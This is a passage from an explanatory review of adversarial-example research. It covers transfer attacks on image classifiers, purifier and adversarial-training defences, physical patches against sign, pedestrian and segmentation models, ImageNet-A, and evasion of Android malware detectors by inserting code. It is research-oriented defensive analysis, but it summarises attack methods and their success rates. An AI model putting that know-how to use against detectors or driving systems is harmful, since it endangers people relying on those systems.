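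The two earlier studies with people also found faults in common measures. Sharif and colleagues got an SSIM of 0.95 when they swapped one actor's face for another's, but only 0.87 when they added random noise to the original. The slightly rotated horse scored 0.36, although people can hardly tell it from the original. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, SSIM, network features and a distance between the images' distributions of pixel values all gave significantly different scores to changes that people could only just notice.

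Fazlija and colleagues also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rate the images on the same scale as people. Rating all 2,966 photographs would cost about $5, compared with about £215 for a study with participants. GPT-4o gave negative ratings to between 89% and 95% of the altered images from SemAdv, cAdv, NCF and DiffAttack, and positive ratings to 96% of the real ones. It was much less reliable on the subtler attacks, giving negative ratings to 61% of ACA's images and only 29% of AdvPP's. It rated AdvPP's images 0.50 on average, while people rated them −0.52. GPT-4o can therefore cheaply flag images whose changes people will probably notice, but a high rating doesn't show that people will miss the changes.

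## What do norm-bounded transfer tests miss about defences?

A defence trained for one norm ball can look strong against transfer attacks within that ball and still fail against other kinds of change to the input. Transfer tests can also miss weaknesses inside the ball, because attacks made on an ordinary surrogate are often a poor measure of a defended target's robustness.

### A digit model outside its ball

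Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits to withstand L-infinity changes of up to 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale, then invited others to attack it within that limit. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, dropped the limit. They made their examples on three undefended networks, so this was a transfer attack. For a wrong label $t$, their method, EAD, minimises

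$$c\,h(x',t)+\beta\lVert x'-x\rVert_1+\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2$$

Here $h$ falls until the surrogates' score for $t$ exceeds the next-highest score by a margin κ. The weights are $c$ and $\beta$. The L1 term favours large changes to a few pixels over small changes to many. The table gives results for untargeted attacks on 1,000 digits.

| Attack | Fooled the defended model | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
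| EAD, κ = 10 | 39.9% | 0.80 | 2.6 | 19 |
| EAD, κ = 30 | 94.5% | 0.97 | 4.2 | 34 |
| EAD, κ = 50 | 99.6% | 1.00 | 5.8 | 58 |
| PGD, ε = 0.8 | 99.9% | 0.80 | 13.3 | 271 |

Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives an L2 norm of 8.4 and an L1 norm of 235. The EAD examples are well below both figures, so they are large only in L∞ norm, which the defence was trained to limit. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack also reached a 99.1% success rate at κ = 50, so the weakness isn't specific to L1.

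For example, suppose a defence rounds every pixel to black or white before the model classifies the digit. Changing a black or white pixel by 0.3 then has no effect, even if the attacker changes all 784. But changing one pixel by 0.8 flips it to the opposite colour.

Sharma and Chen describe the visual distortion as minimal, but the images they use to show this come from the setting with a 39.9% success rate. They also didn't have anyone check the labels. This matters for digits because Sharif and colleagues' editor made people misread them by changing about 35 pixels. At κ = 50, the total change equals turning 58 pixels from black to white, so some of those digits may no longer show the original number.

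Training with a larger norm bound didn't solve the problem. When Sharma and Chen retrained the model with a bound of 0.4, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 98% to 11%, about the same as guessing.

The good score inside the ball follows almost directly from the training. If $B$ is the ball and $\delta'$ is any transferred change inside it, then for a target $f_t$

$$\mathbf 1\big[f_t(x+\delta')\ne y\big]\ \le\ \max_{\delta\in B}\ \mathbf 1\big[f_t(x+\delta)\ne y\big]$$

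where $\mathbf 1$ is 1 if the model is wrong and 0 otherwise. Adversarial training tries to reduce the right-hand side. Sharma and Chen's retrained model at 0.3 classified 91% of digits correctly under direct PGD attack. If PGD comes close to the worst case, no transfer attack inside the ball can fool the model much more than 9% of the time. A transfer test there mostly repeats what a direct test has already measured.

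### Two purifiers with opposite weaknesses

A purifier is a program meant to remove adversarial changes from an image before the classifier receives it. Zhao and colleagues tested two purifiers in their comparison of 23 transfer attacks. DiffPure adds random noise to the image, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and, ideally, the adversarial change with it. NRP is a network trained to undo changes that disturb a classifier's internal features.

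The table shows how often each target was wrong, with every attack limited to 16/255. It also includes two adversarially trained classifiers.

| Target | Unaltered | PGD | DI | CDA | RFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 8.3% | 13.1% | 16.1% | 62.0% | 69.4% |
| NRP | 9.8% | 78.9% | 81.4% | 3.9% | 21.0% |
| Trained for L-infinity, 8/255 | 22.2% | 22.1% | 22.9% | 26.0% | 62.0% |
| Trained for L2, 3.0 | 23.0% | 61.2% | 62.3% | 73.2% | 87.3% |

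DiffPure does better than NRP against PGD but worse against the generative attack CDA, so someone who tested with only one of these attacks would choose a defence based on which attack they used. The norm bound can't explain this reversal because both attacks obey the same one.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference between DiffPure, which works better against PGD, and NRP, which works better against CDA, to the frequency of the changes each attack makes. PGD produces fine speckle that varies from pixel to pixel (high frequency), much like the noise DiffPure adds and removes. CDA produces broader patterns (low frequency), which survive the added noise, and the diffusion model then keeps them as part of the picture. NRP's training examples contained such patterns, so it removes them well but leaves much of the speckle.

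This explanation also fits RFA, which makes smooth changes. Across all the attacks and PGD, the rank correlation between success against DiffPure and success against NRP is about −0.4, so attacks that beat one purifier tend to do worse against the other. But GAP and BIA, which are generative attacks like CDA, are exceptions. NRP stops both, and they fooled DiffPure only 17% and 20% of the time, so frequency is probably only part of the reason.

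NRP's result for CDA is also odd, because 3.9% is lower than its error rate on unaltered images. Perhaps NRP damages images that lack the patterns it was trained to remove.

The classifier trained for L-infinity made about as many errors on PGD images as on unaltered ones. Of the 23 transfer attacks, only RFA with an L-infinity-trained surrogate raised the classifier's error rate by more than about 4 points. That surrogate was trained for the same norm and radius as the target, which suggests that the other attacks failed largely because their surrogates were too different from it.

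Zhao and colleagues attribute the weaker results of the L2-trained classifier to its different norm, but its training radius was also much smaller, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the norm from that of the size. On a 224×224 image, an L2 radius of 3 allows an RMSE of about 2 on the 0–255 pixel scale, while an L-infinity radius of 8/255 allows up to 8.

### Does robustness carry over to other kinds of change?

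So far, the attacker has made examples on one model and tried them on another. A separate question is whether a model trained to resist one kind of change also resists other kinds. Researchers sometimes call this "transfer" too, but they usually test it with white-box attacks on the model itself, without a surrogate like the one NCF used to reach 92% success against an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

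Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained ResNet-50s on 100 ImageNet classes against several sizes of five kinds of change: L1, L2, L-infinity, elastic warping and changes to the frequency values that JPEG compression stores. Training against strong warping made models more resistant to strong warping but less resistant to all the other kinds. Compared with training against L-infinity, training against L2 gave slightly lower accuracy against L-infinity attacks and higher accuracy against everything else.

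One L2-trained model seemed to resist weak warping well but failed against strong warping, so a test at only one strength could have suggested either that the model resists warping or that it doesn't.

A follow-up paper, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), added attacks that draw fog, snow or striped noise over the image and adjust the pattern to fool the model. It scored each model's accuracy against an attack as a percentage of the best accuracy that training against that attack had achieved. The last column averages this score over six attacks that the models had not trained on.

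| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | L-infinity score | Score on six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L2, RMSE of about 6 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

As the training bound grows from 4/255 to 16/255, the L-infinity score rises by 17 points while the score on unseen attacks falls by about 5. Someone who measured only L-infinity robustness would miss that decline. All the adversarially trained models still do much better on unseen attacks than the normally trained one, so training for a norm ball also helps outside it.

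Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues later rewrote *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) around a larger set of attacks. Their main score is the average accuracy under eight of them. Each attack has a norm bound, but the bound applies to the attack's own settings, such as the brightness of each snowflake, rather than to the pixels. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 1.6%, one trained against L-infinity attacks at 8/255 scored 10.0%, and one trained against L2 attacks scored 13.9%.

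They recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline, but its lead over L-infinity training comes entirely from the JPEG attack, under which the L2-trained model was 39.7% accurate and the L-infinity-trained one 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, the two models averaged 10.2% and 10.4% respectively. The JPEG result isn't very surprising, because the transform behind JPEG roughly preserves the L2 length of a change but not its largest pixel value.

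A network could also score fairly well without L-infinity robustness. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a modern network without adversarial training, had 0% accuracy against L-infinity changes of 4/255 but scored 19.2% on the eight attacks, almost twice the score of the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50. It is much larger and learned from more data, so this doesn't show that adversarial training is useless. A vision transformer trained for L-infinity at 4/255 scored 25.8%. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness are correlated but distinct.

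### Training against a perceptual distance

If no pixel norm covers enough kinds of change, a defence could use a distance closer to what people see. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, did this with LPIPS. They pass both images through a network, rescale its internal responses and list them as a vector $\phi(x)$. The attacker may make any change that satisfies

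$$\lVert\phi(x')-\phi(x)\rVert_2\le\epsilon$$

This bound is still an L2 ball, but it is measured in the network's features instead of in pixels. A slight rotation that changes most pixel values can fit inside the ball if it barely changes the features.

The attacker's best small step also changes. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss and $J$ is the Jacobian of the features with respect to the pixels, the step points along $(J^{\top}J)^{-1}g$. This favours pixel changes that raise the loss but barely affect the features. If the features were the pixels themselves, $J$ would be the identity and the step would be the ordinary L2 step.

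Laidlaw and colleagues trained a model on examples from this ball and tested it against five attacks: L2, L-infinity, JPEG, warping and recolouring. They counted an image as a success only if the model withstood all five. On 100 ImageNet classes, the success rate was 0.5% with L-infinity training, 12.3% with L2 training and 32.5% with perceptual training, although the perceptual model had not trained on any of the five attacks.

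Later results are less impressive. When Kaufmann and colleagues tested perceptual training on their own attacks and 100 classes, it scored 26.2%, against 22.6% for the best norm-trained model. Adding a penalty that keeps the model's high-level features stable raised this to 29.5%. Part of the difference from earlier results comes from the scoring, because a single weakness lowers the score much more when a model must withstand every attack than when results are averaged across attacks. Even so, the gain on new attacks looks modest.

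The feature ball can also contain changes that no current defence handles. Laidlaw and colleagues' strongest attack within this ball reduced the accuracy of the most robust classifier they studied to 2.4%.

They support LPIPS with a study in which it correlated well with how visible people found seven kinds of change at several sizes. Fazlija and colleagues found much weaker correlations with people's ratings. The two results are compatible because LPIPS may distinguish weak changes from strong ones but not predict which of the images produced by one attack looks most suspicious.

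### How the budget changes the verdict

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use a main L-infinity budget of 4/255 instead of the usual 16/255. They argue that an untargeted attack at 16/255 may succeed by degrading the image, even if the surrogate and target share no particular weakness. They test on 500 images that all the compared systems classify correctly before the attack.

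The table shows average transfer success at both budgets. OPS is a recent attack designed to transfer. PGDTransfer is ordinary PGD, except that it computes gradients through a purifier as well as the classifier.

| Surrogate | Targets | Attack | 4/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Three ordinary networks | PGD | 2.8% | 6.2% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Three ordinary networks | OPS | 14.3% | 71.9% |
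| Adversarially trained | Other adversarially trained networks | PGD | 5.8% | 37.2% |
| Adversarially trained | Other adversarially trained networks | OPS | 5.9% | 48.5% |
| DDIM, a fast diffusion purifier | Eight purifiers and no purifier | PGDTransfer | 80.4% | 100% |

OPS seems to fool adversarially trained networks with about half of its examples at a budget of 16/255, but with only 6% at 4/255. Its advantage over plain PGD on these networks also disappears at the smaller budget.

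A perturbation budget of 16/255 hides the differences between purifiers. PGDTransfer always succeeded at that budget, so DiffPure looked no better than no purifier. At 4/255, PGDTransfer's success rate ranged from 58% to 96% across the eight purifiers.

Image degradation is a less certain explanation for the high rates at 16/255. Every attack gets weaker with a smaller budget, so the fall from 71.9% to 14.3% doesn't identify the cause. PGD fooled the ordinary networks only 6.2% of the time at 16/255, so a change within that limit isn't enough by itself to cause many errors. However, OPS degrades images more than PGD, at least by LPIPS in Dai and colleagues' results. A control with noise of the same L2 norm as the OPS changes would help settle this.

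Wang, Zheng and colleagues also tested targeted attacks at 16/255, which are harder to achieve just by degrading the image. OPS made the other ordinary networks give the chosen label 11.7% of the time, and no other attack exceeded 1.6%. This supports their concern, although targeted attacks are also harder for other reasons.

An attack's success against DiffPure depends heavily on the surrogate. An ordinary PGD attack at 4/255, made directly on the classifier behind the purifier, fooled the combined system only 6.0% of the time. PGDTransfer, with the same budget, fooled it 63.6% of the time, about as often as CDA did at 16/255 in Zhao and colleagues' test. DiffPure therefore seemed strong against PGD partly because the attacks did not account for purification.

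PGDTransfer's surrogate and target systems used the same ResNet-50 classifier, an advantage that most transfer attacks lack. Wang, Zheng and colleagues chose this setup to isolate the effect of the purifiers. The 80.4% therefore measures transfer between purifiers for an attacker who already has the classifier, and a real attacker would probably do worse.

Even within the norm bound, transfer tests missed much of the vulnerability of their four adversarially trained classifiers. At 4/255, direct PGD attacks fooled these networks 30% of the time on average, but examples transferred between them succeeded only 6% of the time. At 16/255, the figures were 85% and 37%. Examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time at 4/255, despite the identical architecture. A low transfer rate may only mean that the attacker chose a poor surrogate.

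A test should also include the budget a defence was designed for. PubDef's designers trained this defence on transferred examples from 24 public models and tested it at 4/255. In Zhao and colleagues' test at 16/255, the DI attack fooled it 85.5% of the time, which is useful to know but doesn't contradict the original results at 4/255.

### A guarantee inside the ball

Defenders of norm-based methods can reply that a certificate still proves robustness to every attack inside the stated ball, whatever the surrogate, including attacks not yet invented. It also covers recolourings and redrawn images whose pixel changes are small enough. No set of test attacks can provide this guarantee, because a model that withstands eight kinds of change may fail against a ninth.

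The reply is strongest for certified defences, which come with a proof of robustness. Adversarial training provides no such proof, but Sharma and Chen's examples still don't refute the digit model's claim, because they lie outside the norm ball it covers.

However, a certificate guarantees robustness only within its radius. On a 224×224 image, an L2 certificate of radius 3 covers neither a typical PGD example at 16/255 nor a one-pixel shift of the gravel photograph.

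## What happens where a pixel norm has no clear meaning?

Many attackers work under limits that a pixel norm can't measure. A printed sticker has to work from different angles, and malware still has to run after its author disguises it. Attacks transfer under some of these limits but not under others. Unaltered photographs can fool many models, so transfer doesn't require a small norm. Removing the norm limit doesn't guarantee transfer either, because some visible patches work only against the model the attacker trained them on.

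### A sticker that models call a toaster

A patch attack replaces part of a picture. The attacker may use any colours inside the patch but can't change anything outside it, so the natural limit is the patch's area. Suppose a patch covers 10% of a 224×224 image and changes the values under it by a root-mean-square of 100 steps. The L2 norm of the change is then about 48, roughly twice the maximum of 24.3 under the usual L-infinity bound, even though 90% of the picture is unchanged.

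Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, designed a patch to make a classifier report "toaster" whatever else is in view. They chose the patch $p$ that maximises

$$\mathbb E_{x,t,l}\big[\log \Pr(\text{toaster}\mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

Here $A$ rotates or resizes the patch according to $t$ and pastes it onto photograph $x$ at location $l$. The average runs over many photographs, transformations and locations, so the attacker doesn't need to know the scene in advance. A norm-bounded attack usually computes a new perturbation for each image, but anyone can print this patch and reuse it.

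In the paper's best-known demonstration, VGG-16 classifies a photograph of a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. Putting the printed sticker on the table changes the label to "toaster" with 99% confidence. This doesn't show transfer, because VGG-16 was one of the five networks used to train the patch.

For the transfer test, Brown and colleagues trained a patch on four of the networks and tried it on the fifth, using 400 photographs for each patch size. They inserted the patches digitally, without printing or photographing them. The trained patches were far more effective than a picture of a real toaster. A photograph with a toaster in it arguably deserves the label "toaster", so this comparison tests whether the patches worked only by resembling one. If they had, the picture of a real toaster should have done at least as well.

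This is also some evidence that targeted attacks can transfer without a norm bound, which the recolouring and diffusion studies did not test. But the attack used four surrogate models, and it needed a much larger patch than it takes to cause any error in one known image on one known model.

Transfer was weaker in the physical world. The printed patch fooled a third-party image-recognition app only when it filled a significant part of the picture. Brown and colleagues suggest this may be partly because they had not adjusted the patch's colours for printing. They also advise keeping the patch within 20 degrees of upright.

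A norm can still be useful inside the patch. Brown and colleagues disguised a patch by keeping it close to a chosen starting picture, either with an L-infinity limit or by penalising the L2 distance. A patch disguised as a tie-dye pattern with a peace sign kept much of its effectiveness. Here the norm measures how closely the patch matches its disguise, and the change to the whole photograph can still be large.

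### Patches that transfer and patches that don't

Later studies have tested patches on other tasks, with very different results. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) places patches along the edges of traffic signs and tests them on four recognition networks. The attack succeeded up to 74.0% of the time on networks other than the one used to make it, even though it includes nothing meant to improve transfer. Patches made on two ResNets and a MobileNet transferred poorly to the fourth network, Gtsrb-CNN, perhaps because its architecture is different. The study tested transfer only on images that had already fooled the surrogate, so 74.0% is a "fooling rate" in Gu and colleagues' sense, which is usually higher than a success rate over all images.

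Object detectors find and label every object in a scene. Researchers usually measure their average precision, which falls when a detector misses objects or reports ones that aren't there. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) limits the attacker to camouflage patterns in a chosen set of colours. Across several detectors from the YOLO family and five colour palettes, these patterns lowered average precision by about 37% relative to reference patterns. The reference patterns are a sensible control because any strange clothing might make a person harder to detect. But since all the detectors belong to one family, the result provides little evidence about transfer to detectors with a different design.

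The patches in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) also transferred in both directions between YOLO models and Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different architecture.

Patches transferred much less well between segmentation models, which assign a class such as "road" or "car" to every pixel. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) trained patches on street scenes for convolutional networks and a vision transformer, with a random patch as a baseline. It concludes that a patch trained on one model is "practically only useful for that model". The patches still worked on street scenes outside their training data and on images twice as wide as the training crops.

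None of these attacks had to keep the change small, so the absence of a norm bound can't explain why some patches transfer and others don't. The task may matter, because a classifier outputs one label for the whole image, and a patch only has to change that label. A segmentation model labels every pixel, and the patch has to affect pixels it doesn't cover. How far the effect spreads depends on the architecture. The segmentation study found that in vision transformers it reaches distant parts of the image, because self-attention lets every region influence every other.

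Whether patches transfer matters for safety because someone who puts up a patch beside a road probably won't know which model a passing car uses. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes this point about driving systems that process both images and text. If patches rarely transfer, using different architectures in different cars would offer some protection. The study measures transfer by dividing an attack's success rate on another model by its success rate on the original one. A score of 80% could mean that the attack succeeds 80% of the time on the other model and 100% on the original, or only 8% and 10%.

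### Photographs that nobody altered

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduces ImageNet-A, a dataset of 7,500 real, unaltered photographs selected because a model got them wrong. A p-norm doesn't apply because there is no original to compare each photograph with. Strictly speaking, these aren't adversarial examples, which are altered inputs, but models get them wrong and people mostly get them right. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students would label about 90% correctly.

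The supply of photographs limits the attacker here. For dragonflies, Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 81,413 pictures from iNaturalist, a website where people post and label wildlife photographs. They ran two ResNet-50s on ten crops of each picture and deleted the picture if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the right class more than 15% confidence. This left 8,925 pictures. They then limited how many pictures could share the same wrong label, which left 1,452, and picked 80 clear ones by hand.

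The filter used only ResNet-50s, so the accuracy of other models shows whether the errors transfer. Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% of normal ImageNet photographs from the same 200 classes right. On ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues found much lower accuracy:

| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2% |
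| VGG-16 | 2.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base (vision transformer) | 28.2% |

DenseNet-121 did no better than a new ResNet-50, even though it has a different architecture and wasn't used to choose the images. The vision transformer still got 72% of the images wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast their images, which fooled every family of models they tested, with an earlier finding that most norm-bounded examples transfer only within a family.

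Some of these errors might have occurred without the filter, because the downloaded photographs differ from ImageNet's and may be harder for every model. Accuracy on the unfiltered downloads would show how many. The dragonfly figures suggest that the filter accounts for most of the errors, since it removed 89% of the pictures, presumably nearly all because a ResNet-50 recognised the dragonfly in at least one crop. Picking clear photographs by hand should also have made the final set easier.

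The errors seem to come from shortcuts that many models learn. After looking at tens of thousands of candidate images, Hendrycks and colleagues report that classifiers associate hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels, and rely heavily on colour and texture. One network confidently labelled a picture "banana" but classified it correctly after they changed the colours. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' explanation that adversarial examples transfer because models learn the same features. A misleading background is a far larger signal than a pixel change of 16/255, but it can cause errors through a shared feature in the same way.

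Training against norm-bounded changes didn't help. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 1.7% on ImageNet-A, slightly below the ordinary one. Pretraining on about ten times as much labelled data raised a ResNet-50's accuracy only to 11.4%. Even training directly on 80% of ImageNet-A didn't clearly improve accuracy on the remaining 20%, which suggests that the photographs don't share one simple misleading feature that a model could learn to ignore.

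Current models do far better. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports 92.6% accuracy for its largest image model and 90.5% for SigLIP2, a competing model. Both match images with written class names and had no training specific to these classes. Their accuracy is close to the graduate students' estimated 90%.

Larger models and more data both seem to have contributed. The smallest version of Perception Encoder, whose image network is about the size of DeiT-base, scored 62.4%, more than twice DeiT-base's score. DeiT-base was trained only on ImageNet, while Perception Encoder was trained on 5.4 billion images with captions. The small version also learned from the large one, so data may not account for the whole difference. Training sets of that size may contain some of the ImageNet-A photographs, which came from public websites.

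These scores show that the old errors no longer transfer to the best models. Those models may still share other errors, which this test could miss because its photographs come from a search against two ResNet-50s. Someone could check by running the same search against a current model and testing the results on others. Attackers who use norm-bounded examples do the equivalent whenever they switch to a newer surrogate.

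The conclusion also depends on how strictly one defines transfer. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) counts the images as transferring if an unseen model does not do significantly better on them than the model used for filtering. By that standard, they transfer to DenseNet-121 but probably not to DeiT-base, at 28.2%. They still transfer well to DeiT-base by the usual measure.

### Programs that must still run

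An image classifier receives pixel values, but a malware detector usually receives a summary of the program. DREBIN, a well-known detector for Android, uses a 1 or a 0 to record whether an app contains each of a set of permissions, web addresses, functions and other components. A linear classifier then adds up the weights of the components that are present. A p-norm on this list counts how many entries changed, which has little to do with whether the app still works.

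Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, replace the norm with four constraints:

- The attacker can make only certain edits, such as adding code but not removing it.
- The program must keep its intended behaviour.
- It must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- It must survive ordinary processing, such as a tool that deletes unused code.

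No program can decide in general whether two pieces of software behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues define the second constraint by a set of tests that both versions must pass. The fourth constraint rules out some attacks that would otherwise look successful. For example, one earlier attack only added entries to an app's manifest, the file that lists its permissions and components. A simple check for unused permissions can remove such entries before classification.

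The attacker also has to turn a desired list of features back into a working program. Adding one feature may require code that brings in others. If the original features are $x$, the intended changes are $\delta$ and the unintended ones are $\eta$, the detector scores

$$h(x+\delta+\eta)$$

Pierazzi and colleagues call $\eta$ the side-effect features. They are a particular problem for transfer, because the attacker can check their effect on the surrogate but not on the target.

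For example, suppose a positive score means malware, and an app scores 2.0 on two linear detectors. The attacker adds a harmless-looking component, which requires an extra function call and a web address:

| Version of the app | Surrogate's score | Target's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| With the intended feature only | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| With the side effects too | −0.4 | 0.4 |

The change to the features transfers, but the actual program doesn't. The side effects could just as easily have helped the attacker, since they don't follow the gradient. But they can't help an attack that has already gone as far past the surrogate's boundary as the permitted features allow. They can only leave the margin the same or reduce it, and a wide margin usually helps an example transfer.

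Digital images don't have this problem because an attacker can set each pixel value independently, and any list of legal pixel values is an image. A printed sticker is closer to malware in this respect, since printing and photographing it change its colours in ways the attacker can't fully control.

Pierazzi and colleagues tested their approach on a dataset of about 170,000 Android apps. They took working pieces of code from harmless apps and inserted them into malicious ones, along with any other code those pieces needed. They only added code, to avoid interfering with the malicious functions. The method produced thousands of altered apps, taking a few minutes each on average. It evaded both the malware detector DREBIN and a hardened version that spreads its weights over more features.

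This shows that attacks are possible under realistic limits, but it doesn't test transfer, because the attacker knew everything about both detectors. The evidence for transfer comes from experiments such as Demontis and colleagues' malware attacks, which limited the number of added features and transferred to other detectors to varying degrees. Testing the inserted code on detectors the attacker hadn't seen would show how much of that transfer remains despite the side effects of inserting code.

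A limit on the number of changed features may also be the wrong limit. Pierazzi and colleagues argue that it matters less for real programs, because an attacker can add a lot of code if the app still works and looks plausible. This freedom could help attacks transfer by giving the attacker a wider margin, but each addition may bring more side effects.

*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) points out that security classifiers commonly have only two classes. With two classes, the only wrong label for malware is "harmless", so targeted and untargeted attacks are the same. The finding that targeted attacks are hard to transfer between ImageNet models therefore doesn't apply to these classifiers.

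### Speech and text

A sound recording is also a list of numbers, so researchers can calculate the p-norm of a change to one. But the attacker's real limit is what listeners hear. People hear some frequencies better than others, and a loud sound can hide a quieter one near it in pitch, so two changes with the same norm can differ greatly in how noticeable they are.

Abdullah and colleagues reviewed attacks on speech systems in 2020 and found that those made by optimisation transfer poorly between systems. One likely reason is that the attacker usually wants the system to transcribe a particular sentence. If each word of a five-word command transferred half the time, independently, the whole command would transfer only about 3% of the time. This resembles targeted transfer between image classifiers, but with far more possible outputs. Transfer is easier for an attacker who only wants the transcript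 to be wrong.

Text has no equivalent of a slightly brighter pixel, so an attacker has to change, add or delete whole characters or words while keeping the sentence's meaning. A small limit on the number of edits doesn't ensure this. It would allow changing "the film was good" to "the film was not good", which adds one word and reverses the meaning, but it might forbid "I enjoyed the movie", which replaces most of the words and roughly keeps the meaning.

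Some evidence comes from unaltered text that researchers selected because a model fails on it, much as the photographs in ImageNet-A were chosen. Hendrycks and colleagues report that such text examples do not reliably transfer, even to weaker models. They cite a test in which the errors of BERT, a language model from 2018, did not reliably carry over to the weaker GPT-1. They therefore did not assume that their photographs would transfer.

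The contrast may come from how the examples were selected rather than from a difference between text and images. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the text datasets exclude only the easiest examples, while ImageNet-A includes only the hardest. A photograph that two networks fail to recognise in any of ten crops is more likely to be hard for other models than a question that is just not easy for BERT, because the question's difficulty may depend on a quirk of BERT.
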